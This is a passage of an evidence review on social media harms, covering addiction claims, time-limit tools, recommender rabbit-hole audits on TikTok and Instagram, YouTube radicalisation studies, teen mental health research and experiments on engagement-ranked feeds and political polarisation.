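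Participants in Anderson and Wood's research were 44 years old on average, so it provides little evidence about teenagers. Esther Rincón, a psychologist at San Pablo CEU University in Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that clinicians see very serious cases, including children who fail at school, but that the manuals contain no agreed way to diagnose them. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, accepts that "addiction" may fit a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not the vast majority. Nesi thinks using the term precisely also helps to hold platforms responsible, because calling average use an addiction shifts attention from platform design to diagnosing individuals.

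The dispute matters for treatment and for lawsuits that allege addiction, but a person can lose control without qualifying for a diagnosis. Someone who scrolls for 48 minutes a day more than they would choose in advance, and loses sleep over it, is worse off by their own judgement. The deactivation experiments suggest that the average effect on mood is small, so the stronger reasons for concern are lost time and sleep, and the minority with the most severe problems.

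### What time-limit tools achieve

Most large platforms and phones offer time limits, but few people use them. The tools are often buried in settings menus, and most built-in ones, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let users override a limit immediately. Uptake reached 89% in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment after a survey guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use. The researchers expect that simply offering the tool would have achieved less.

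They also varied how strict the limits were. Some participants could extend a limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. A delay can help because people are less tempted when deciding whether to watch in 20 minutes than when deciding whether to watch now. It also lets someone who really needs the app get more time, whereas people may abandon a tool that never allows extensions. It is still unclear how long the delay should be.

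Reminders require less effort from the user. In *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), researchers showed 72 people a pop-up modelled on TikTok's and Instagram's own reminders whenever they had scrolled for 15 minutes without a break, then measured how long they kept scrolling. That time alone can't show whether a reminder works, because people might have stopped then anyway. Showing that requires a comparison with people who get no reminder. Reminders can even backfire, as when the Chinese platform's bedtime campaign increased late-night use.

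All these tools work best for people who know they have a problem and want to fix it. Participants in the 2020 experiment consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, and teenagers may not want limits at all. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song therefore suggest that governments could require default limits that users can change. In July 2026, the British government similarly proposed limiting infinite scrolling by default from spring 2027, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media curfew proposed for older teens*, and adding a midnight curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds. The curfew would be voluntary, according to ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026), so its effect will depend on how many teenagers keep to it.

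## Do recommenders lead vulnerable users into harmful content?

The harm from an hour of scrolling depends partly on what the feed shows. A rabbit hole is a run of increasingly similar or extreme recommendations based on a user's earlier interactions. People who are depressed, lonely or unhappy with their bodies may linger over videos that make them feel worse, and a recommender that counts viewing time will then show them more of these videos.

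### Why many mild videos can do what one cannot

Platforms mostly moderate one item at a time. A clip of a teenager crying to a sad song breaks no rule, and neither does a woman's account of how little she ate that day. Most viewers would forget either within minutes. But sixty such clips in an evening may keep a viewer's mind on their problems, a habit that psychologists call rumination and associate with depression. They can also make hopelessness or extreme dieting look normal, because everyone on the screen seems to live that way.

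TikTok has acknowledged that "certain types of concentrated content" may cause harm without breaking its rules. It did so in its 2024 risk assessment, which Amnesty International quotes. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

Harmful posts can be a small share of what a vulnerable user sees. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, viewed 16,000 Instagram posts in the last six months of her life, of which roughly 13% related to suicide, depression or self-harm. That is about 11 a day, among some 77 on other subjects. A coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. A Meta representative told the inquest that the posts were "nuanced and complicated" and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online. This is a good reason not to delete every sad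 post, since such posts may help their authors and comfort some readers, but it is a weaker reason for a recommender to keep showing them to the same child.

Short experiments suggest that a series of videos can affect viewers immediately. Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, showed 273 women aged 18 to 28 either clips that promoted disordered eating or neutral ones. Watching the harmful clips for less than ten minutes lowered the women's satisfaction with their bodies. The experiment didn't measure how long this effect lasts. Nobody watched just one clip, so the results also don't show how the effect grows with repetition.

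### What test accounts have found on TikTok

Researchers look for rabbit holes mainly with sock-puppet audits, running artificial accounts and recording what a platform recommends. For Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), researchers set up 40 TikTok accounts registered as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya, and analysed 31 of them. Each account ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. Some were used to simulate an interest in mental health by rewatching videos that carried certain words or hashtags and skipping all others.

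After five to six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were both related to mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as accounts without that interest received. In a manual review of 540 of the videos, the potentially harmful share rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth.

When people operated the accounts themselves, the feed changed faster. On an account in the Philippines, 58% of the videos from the twelfth minute onwards were about anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide and were classed as potentially harmful. On a Kenyan account, 72% of the videos after the first 20 minutes were about mental health struggles.

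TikTok has since told European regulators that it prevents "concentrated content" on topics such as sadness, loneliness and weight loss. Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) tested that claim in France. A researcher operated three accounts registered as 13-year-olds and watched videos about sadness or mental health twice each. Within 15 to 20 minutes, all three feeds consisted almost entirely of videos about mental health, up to half of them sad or depressive. Within three hours, all three accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. TikTok did not comment on these findings. A few months earlier, Amnesty had asked the company what had changed since 2023, and it listed well-being measures, most of which already existed.

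The researchers then copied parts of one account's viewing history onto 12 automated accounts and collected the next recommendations without reacting to them, which measures a single round of the feedback loop. When watched sad videos made up 4.9% of the history, sad videos made up almost 13% of the recommendations, about 2.6 times the share. When they made up 7.6% of the history, the share in the recommendations was 16%, about 2.1 times as high. The feed responded less to videos about self-harm and suicide.

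The 4.9% figure understates the account's interest in sad videos. The original account had rewatched them and skipped most of the rest, so nearly everything it watched was sad. A teenager who watches one sad video in twenty and enjoys the other nineteen would give TikTok different information. In the automated test, depressive and self-harm videos together never exceeded 21.4% of the recommendations, well below the share the researcher had seen when using an account manually. Amnesty attributes the gap partly to videos that had disappeared in the meantime and says that a real user's phone may send TikTok more information.

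#### Newer audits

A later academic audit, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), collected 36,971 videos in France, Italy and Sweden from accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. Some accounts only scrolled, while others scrolled, searched for harmful keywords and scrolled again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, which was 1.5 to 7.5 times the rate under plain scrolling in ten of the twelve combinations of country and age. The increase was temporary. A few searches do not seem to have led these accounts into a lasting rabbit hole, whereas Amnesty's accounts kept confirming their interest with every video.

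Saffari and Pierri also found a high rate of harmful videos without any searching, up to 48.6% for the 19-year-old Italian account. That figure depends on how a language model classified harm. The model labelled a tenth of the videos, and its agreement with native speakers on a test set was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparisons between searching and scrolling are probably more reliable than the percentages.

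The age a user gives may make little difference to how harmful their feed is. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) classified over 7,000 videos and found, in preliminary results, that the feeds of youth and adult accounts were almost equally harmful.

The lowest rate comes from a study that tried to imitate ordinary teenagers. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) used a survey of 683 adolescents to decide how its accounts should behave on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese short-video apps. Of the 186,727 videos it analysed, 6.11% were potentially harmful. The paper classes just over half of those as sexual exploitation of children, which every platform's rules prohibit. The gap between this 6% and Amnesty's 44% can't be attributed to the accounts' behaviour alone, because the platforms and definitions also differ.

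### What an artificial account can and cannot show

When a real person's feed fills with dark videos, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm caused the change or the person went looking for them. Researchers can avoid this problem by using artificial accounts, whose behaviour they control. If two accounts differ only in which videos they rewatch, the recommender must have caused any systematic difference in the videos they are shown next.

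Researchers have to invent the behaviour of the accounts in these audits, and Amnesty does not claim that its accounts behaved like typical users. A real teenager might get bored, follow a link from a friend or tap "not interested", but might also like and share the sad videos, which would give the recommender a stronger signal. Audits of this kind cannot show how many teenagers enter a rabbit hole, how long they stay or whether it harms them.

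Some headline figures also measure very little. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which TikTok showed suicide-related content to a simulated teenager within 2.6 minutes. One early video shows that such content circulates on the platform, but it doesn't establish that the feed is narrowing. Audit results also go out of date quickly because platforms keep changing their systems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found earlier results hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time.

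Researchers can avoid inventing behaviour by asking people to donate the records that platforms hold on them. *AutoLike* (2025) mentions one project in which 347 TikTok users did so. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths et al., 2024) examined about a million videos that TikTok had shown to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The first group received 335% more dieting videos and roughly 44 times as many videos that promoted eating disorders, though the second group received very few of the latter. Real feeds therefore differ in the way the audits would predict, but donated records can't establish how much of the difference each person had asked for.

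### What Meta found when it compared teenagers' feeds

Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal Meta document on the same question, based on data that outsiders lack. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then had researchers review what each had seen there over three months. The researchers counted posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, posts that judged body types, and posts about disordered eating or negative body image, all of which Instagram's rules allowed.

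According to Duan Zhiheng's summary of the Reuters report for the news site cnyes, such posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of what the others saw. The first group also saw nearly twice as much material that Meta classed as mature, risky, violent or distressing, which made up 27% of their feeds.

Meta's researchers stressed that this was a correlation and that some of the teenagers may have sought the posts out. The gap could arise because body dissatisfaction leads people to linger over such posts, because the posts increase the dissatisfaction, or because both happen in turn. The finding matters even if Instagram caused none of the unhappiness, because the teenagers least able to cope with these posts got the most of them. According to tech360.tv, Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive material,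 so the company could hardly have limited it automatically.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making its services safer. By then, Meta had announced that it would bring what teenagers see into line with the PG-13 film rating. TIME reports that in separate tests, which Meta disputes, researchers found Instagram still recommending self-harm and body-image posts that its filters should have blocked for teenagers.

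### The safeguard TikTok withheld from 10% of users

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommender to break up clusters of potentially harmful videos, but kept about 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version as a holdout group. Bloomberg revealed this in August 2026 from a confidential TikTok document that a court had sealed. In *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the test ran for up to a year and that TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed made people use the app less.

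One member of the group was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State. TikTok's system picked Nasca at random on 25 January 2022, and Nasca died by suicide within a month. TikTok reviewed the account in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about the safety of teenagers. Nasca had seen 7,563 videos in the last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. Of these, 73% dealt with sadness or personal struggles without breaking TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke them. Better enforcement alone would therefore have left most of these videos in the feed.

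Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, quotes TikTok's explanation of why the protection was missing. TikTok said its strategies against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design" and called the decision "a delicate balance" between safety and its ability to measure the effect on daily active users and "core metrics". The explanation is evidence of motive, although it is the company's later account of its own decision.

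TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and continued to invest in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules. After New York's attorney general added the experiment to a lawsuit, the company confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with the original version, but denied that this makes the app less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

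Platforms need comparisons like TikTok's test to learn whether a safeguard works. Medical trials also give a new treatment to only some patients, but participants consent, parents consent for children, and independent monitors can stop the trial if one group fares much worse. The users in TikTok's test didn't know they were in it, and some were minors. TikTok also had reason to think the old version was risky, or it would not have built the new one.

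Senator Marsha Blackburn attributes Nasca's decline to the feed. A single case can't establish that, since suicide rarely has one cause and nobody can observe what would have happened with a different feed. The safeguard also may not have changed the feed much. In 2025, the feeds of Amnesty's French accounts filled up with sad videos even though TikTok said it was dispersing them. Millions of people were randomly assigned to two groups, and comparing the groups could help show how much the safeguard changed what users saw. Blackburn and Senator Richard Blumenthal have demanded an explanation from TikTok, and in their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) they asked for the full results, including the differences between the two groups.

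### Does YouTube radicalise its viewers?

The rabbit-hole idea became famous through politics. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in The New York Times that YouTube kept people watching by leading them to ever more extreme videos. Ribeiro and colleagues seemed to support this in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020). According to *AutoLike*, they started with a few known radical channels and gathered related ones through keyword searches and YouTube's recommendations. They analyzed tens of millions of comments and found that many people who commented on white-nationalist videos had earlier commented only on milder ones.

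Later studies that tracked what individuals watched mostly found that people had reached radical content without being led there by an algorithm. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) followed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos. Viewers of such videos tended to visit far-right websites too.

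*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of 1,181 Americans with records of their browsing in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who did not subscribe to them, and those people rarely followed the recommendations they did get.

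In a 2024 experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues more directly separated the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices. They gave several bots the same real person's viewing history. One bot then copied what the person went on to watch, while the others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, especially when that person had watched a lot of partisan material.

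These findings do not clear YouTube entirely. In 2019 it began recommending fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, so data from 2020 onwards may describe a system that had already improved. Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 artificial accounts and found that "problematic" channels made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, but over a third of the accounts encountered them. Recommending an extremist channel's next video to its subscribers is also YouTube's choice, even if it converts nobody.

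I would be wrong to carry the result over to sad teenagers unchanged.

 

Adults who subscribe to a political channel have deliberately chosen it, whereas TikTok selects nearly everything in its main feed and can recommend more videos like one that a user watched for a few extra seconds. Someone in distress who can't look away from a video hasn't deliberately chosen to see many more like it.

### Does social media damage teenagers' mental health?

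Showing that such feeds make young people ill is harder than showing that they exist. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that this analysis combines television, gaming and social media, and does not separate girls from boys. They found a considerably stronger link between social media and poor mental health among girls.

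Neither figure shows what causes what. Depressed teenagers may turn to their phones because they are depressed, and bullying or trouble at home can lead to both. Cohort studies, which follow the same people for years, can at least show which change came first, but two large recent ones disagree:

- Nagata and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, followed 11,876 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use rose above their own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later. Higher symptoms did not predict more use.
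- Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years. They reported in January 2026 that heavier use of social media did not predict later symptoms of anxiety or depression.

Both studies relied on children's own reports of the time they spent and did not record what they watched, so an hour of football counted the same as an hour of dieting advice. How people use an app may matter more than how long they use it. Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 young Americans and found that those whose social media use had become increasingly compulsive had about twice the risk of suicidal behaviour, but they found no link between that risk and total screen time. However, compulsive use could be a symptom of distress rather than its cause.

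Experiments deal with this problem by assigning people to use social media less. *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (Ferguson, 2025) combined 27 of them and found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which could not be distinguished from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch object that the review mixes one-day breaks, when people may miss their apps, with reductions lasting weeks, which look more beneficial. The largest deactivation experiment found gains of only 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, which gives their objection limited support. Davis and Goldfield (2025) found clearer benefits among 220 distressed young people, whom they asked either to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks or to carry on as usual. Those who cut down reported less anxiety and depression, but participants knew which group they were in, so some of the improvement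 may reflect their expectations.

#### Average users and susceptible users

The same small average effect can arise in two very different situations. Suppose 10% of teenagers have symptoms severe enough that a doctor would consider treatment, and social media worsens average symptoms by 0.1 standard deviations.

| Who is affected | Average change | Share above the level |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.1 | 11.9% |
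| One in 20, by 2 standard deviations | 0.1 | 13.3% |

In the second row, 95% of teenagers notice nothing, while the share with serious symptoms among the other 5% rises from 10% to 76%. These numbers are invented, but people do respond differently. Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch adolescents several times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% worse and 44% no different, though these were changes in momentary mood, not illness.

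Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) argued that the harm is large, points out that depression and self-harm among girls rose in several countries in the early 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. He also argues that experiments on individuals miss the main effect, because a teenager who quits alone still has friends who are online. If he is right, the average effects in these experiments understate what would happen if everybody quit. This argument fits the evidence on collective traps, but it makes his claim of large harm difficult to test.

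The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in Nature in 2024 that researchers have looked for large effects for years and mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. When they find a link over time, it is often that young people who already have problems later use social media more. Odgers adds that the timing of the rise fits other explanations, and that blaming phones may distract from them. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

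Odgers has the stronger evidence so far about the average teenager, but it gives little reassurance about the children whom the audits imitate and whom Meta's researchers identified. A platform doesn't have to settle the dispute over population trends before it stops showing these children many versions of the same despairing video. That change would reduce viewing time somewhat while depriving users of very little.

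## Do engagement-ranked feeds make users angrier or more divided?

A feed that ranks by engagement may also change how its users feel about other people. Angry posts draw comments, and Twitter users who got more likes for expressing outrage later expressed slightly more of it. But people can read an angry post without becoming angry, and those who do become angry may calm down the same day.

Public debate tends to run together several effects that researchers measure separately:

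- **Mood:** how angry, sad or happy people feel, either while using an app or over the past week.
- **Affective polarisation:** dislike of people who support the other political party. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).
- **Political opinions:** views on matters such as immigration or the war in Ukraine.

A feed could change one of these and leave the others alone.

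### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter from 11 to 27 February 2023. They recruited 806 Americans and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

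The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Readers felt slightly happier as well as angrier, so the ranking favoured emotional tweets in general, but among political tweets anger rose by far the most. Readers wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order, although Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed.

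Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less hostile than the engagement ranking, but it was less hostile almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Letting people choose may therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones largely avoided this problem, although there were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

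Participants gave their ratings straight after reading each tweet, so the audit can't show how long the feelings lasted. It may also understate the algorithm's influence, because people had probably found some of the accounts they followed through earlier recommendations.

In a later study with similar results, researchers asked 715 X users about their personal values and compared their "For You" feeds with posts from accounts they followed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. Democrats got more of this "ragebait" than others, for reasons that remain unclear, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

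Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that this was "no longer true". Bier said the company had known that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait and had therefore given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, as Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports. The weights X published that month do favour replies between people who follow each other. Bier's claim that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude is harder to check, but Bier did concede that the mechanism had existed.

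Both studies compared feeds without changing what anyone saw. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, in which researchers built their own feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. An engagement-based feed showed roughly 37% more political and morally outraged content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. Bluesky's users lean left, and the feed imitated commercial rankings without reproducing any of them.

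### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

If engagement ranking fills feeds with anger, removing the ranking might make people less hostile. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users consented to take part. For three months from late September, a random part of each group got a chronological feed.

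People used both platforms substantially less. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But Guess and colleagues detected no effect on affective polarisation, opinions about political issues or other key attitudes.

Other experiments in the same project reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, again without detectably changing opinions. Garcia (2023) wrote in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the project showed the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by altering feeds.

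#### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

During the study, Meta temporarily changed its usual algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to Science, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the comparison group's feeds. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does. Guess and colleagues stood by their findings but accepted that a different algorithm might have produced different results.

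The objection matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources, since the measures targeted false claims. It matters less for the finding on polarisation. If the emergency version was also calmer than usual, the experiment may have understated how the normal algorithm affects people's attitudes. But the chronological feed contained fewer uncivil posts than the emergency version, and users' feelings about the other party still did not change.

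The episode also shows that a company can change its algorithm partway through an experiment on a live platform, and outsiders may not find out. Working with the company gives researchers large samples and accurate records, but not control over the comparison.

### X with the algorithm switched on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their study without X's involvement. In summer 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could pay people to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. This let the researchers test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

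| Change, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky positively.

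Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back. That part of the study had three times as many participants, so the researchers would almost certainly have detected a reversal as large as the original shift.

Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts in each kind of feed to explain the shift. In the algorithmic feed, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often, and liberal posts only 3% more often. People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those activists' posts in a chronological feed.

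However, the two groups differed before the experiment. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news. The results held up when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but the researchers could not rule out other differences, such as a stronger desire for control. The effect also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

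### Changing only the hostile posts

Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one of them in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025.

Researchers recruited 1,256 American X users in July and August 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could reorder the "For You" feed. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts with at least four of these features, which made up about a tenth of what participants saw. After three days of normal use, the extension changed the feed for a week. In one experiment it moved flagged posts far down the feed, and in another it inserted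 extra ones at random positions. Each experiment had its own control group.

| Effect compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party after the week (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

These figures come from the 2024 draft by Piccardi and colleagues, and the published version also gives a shift of two points in either direction. The researchers compare this shift to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. That comparison makes the effect sound more certain than it is, because the margin of error on the 2.1 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06, equivalent to between under three months and nearly six years of that rise. They also measured the effect the day after the experiment ended, so it may have faded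 soon afterwards.

Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the study recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and someone who uses X for football would see fewer hostile posts to begin with.

#### Does hostility keep people on the platform?

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) studied whether hostile content benefits platforms. In 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid rude or abusive text from a randomly chosen group of participants. It removed about 7% of the posts, comments and replies, which lowered the average toxicity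 of what the group saw by 73%.

Overall engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, where the effect was strongest, people spent 9% less time and saw 27% fewer ads. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, especially social media such as Reddit.

The researchers also found that toxicity spreads. People who saw less of it wrote posts and comments that were about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote.

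The drop in engagement does not necessarily mean that people enjoyed the hidden posts. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But they seemed to want more money to read further hateful posts than to read neutral ones, which suggests they found them unpleasant. However, people found a profane post more entertaining than a milder version. Toxic content can therefore attract clicks from people who would rather not see it, although people enjoy some of what software classes as toxic.

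Piccardi and colleagues' draft reported no significant effect on engagement, but in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. A week-long study could easily miss an effect as small as the one Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured.

Removing personalisation altogether reduces use of a platform far more. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced some users' personalised feeds with random posts. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and their use of the platform by 35%. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, which suggests that some users seek out such material regardless of the ranking.

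### Why these results can all be right

The experiments' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Replacing one whole feed with another had no detectable effect on affective polarisation on Facebook, Instagram or X, but moving hostile posts up or down the feed did affect it.

One explanation is that a chronological feed changes more than the amount of hostility users see. On Facebook, it contained less incivility but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have had opposing effects on users' feelings. Piccardi and colleagues cut flagged posts by 91% and left most of the feed unchanged, which made any effect of hostility much easier to detect.

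It is harder to explain why X's algorithm shifted users' opinions when Meta's apparently did not. Part of the reason may be that Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, which can understate its effect. Suppose activists write 10% of the posts in someone's chronological feed, and the algorithm raises this to 20%. Over the following months the person follows some of these activists, so a chronological feed would now contain 17%. Researchers who then turn the algorithm off will see activists' share fall from 20% to 17%, and may conclude that the algorithm added three percentage points when it added ten.

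Something like this seems to have happened on X. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to it. The margin of error is wide, but the finding could explain why turning the algorithm off did so little. It could also explain why leaving a platform sometimes affects people's politics when changing the feed does not, since people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation.

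Differences between the platforms may also matter. Meta's algorithm may have promoted a different mix of political content from X's, in which case switching it on might not have moved opinions in any one direction. Nobody has run that experiment on Facebook or Instagram, where almost everyone already had the algorithm.

All these experiments also changed the feeds of only some users. Like ordinary A/B tests, they mostly miss changes in what creators post, and participants with a chronological feed still talked to friends who used the ordinary one. This matters because toxicity spreads. If people who see fewer insults also write fewer, hiding insults from everyone would reduce the number written across the platform. Trials on individuals would then understate the effect of the ranking, though nobody has measured by how much.

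Even three months may also be too short to change party loyalty, which shifts slowly. Views on a current court case or a foreign leader are less settled, which may be why Gauthier and colleagues found effects on them but none on partisanship.

### Mood, hostility and opinions

There is good evidence that engagement ranking affects people's mood while they read, but only weak evidence that it does so for longer. Twitter's ranked tweets made people angrier than chronological ones did, and moving hostile posts down the feed made X users less angry. But Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference when they asked participants about their emotions over the whole week, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on well-being after seven weeks. Even leaving Facebook for five extra weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, so reordering the feed is unlikely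 to do much more for the average user. A few points of extra anger still harm someone who opens the app every day and would have preferred other posts.

The best-supported finding on hostility is that seeing more attacks on the other party makes people slightly colder towards it. A much longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with this. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months. The rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, although participants also reported more negative experiences on social media. An effect of this size after six months gives no sign that small weekly changes add up to large ones.

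The evidence is less clear on whether engagement ranking itself makes users more hostile. Ranking shows them more hostile posts, and seeing hostile posts makes people more hostile, but the experiments that compared whole feeds did not detect an increase in users' hostility. The Bluesky experiment suggests that ranking may change how hostile people think others are more readily than how hostile they are themselves.

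The evidence that an algorithm can shift political opinions comes from one platform in one summer. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate exaggerates how much algorithms expose people to problematic content and how much social media causes polarisation. The X result doesn't refute them, because only about a fifth of American adults use X, and its algorithm moved opinions in one direction without widening the divide between the parties.

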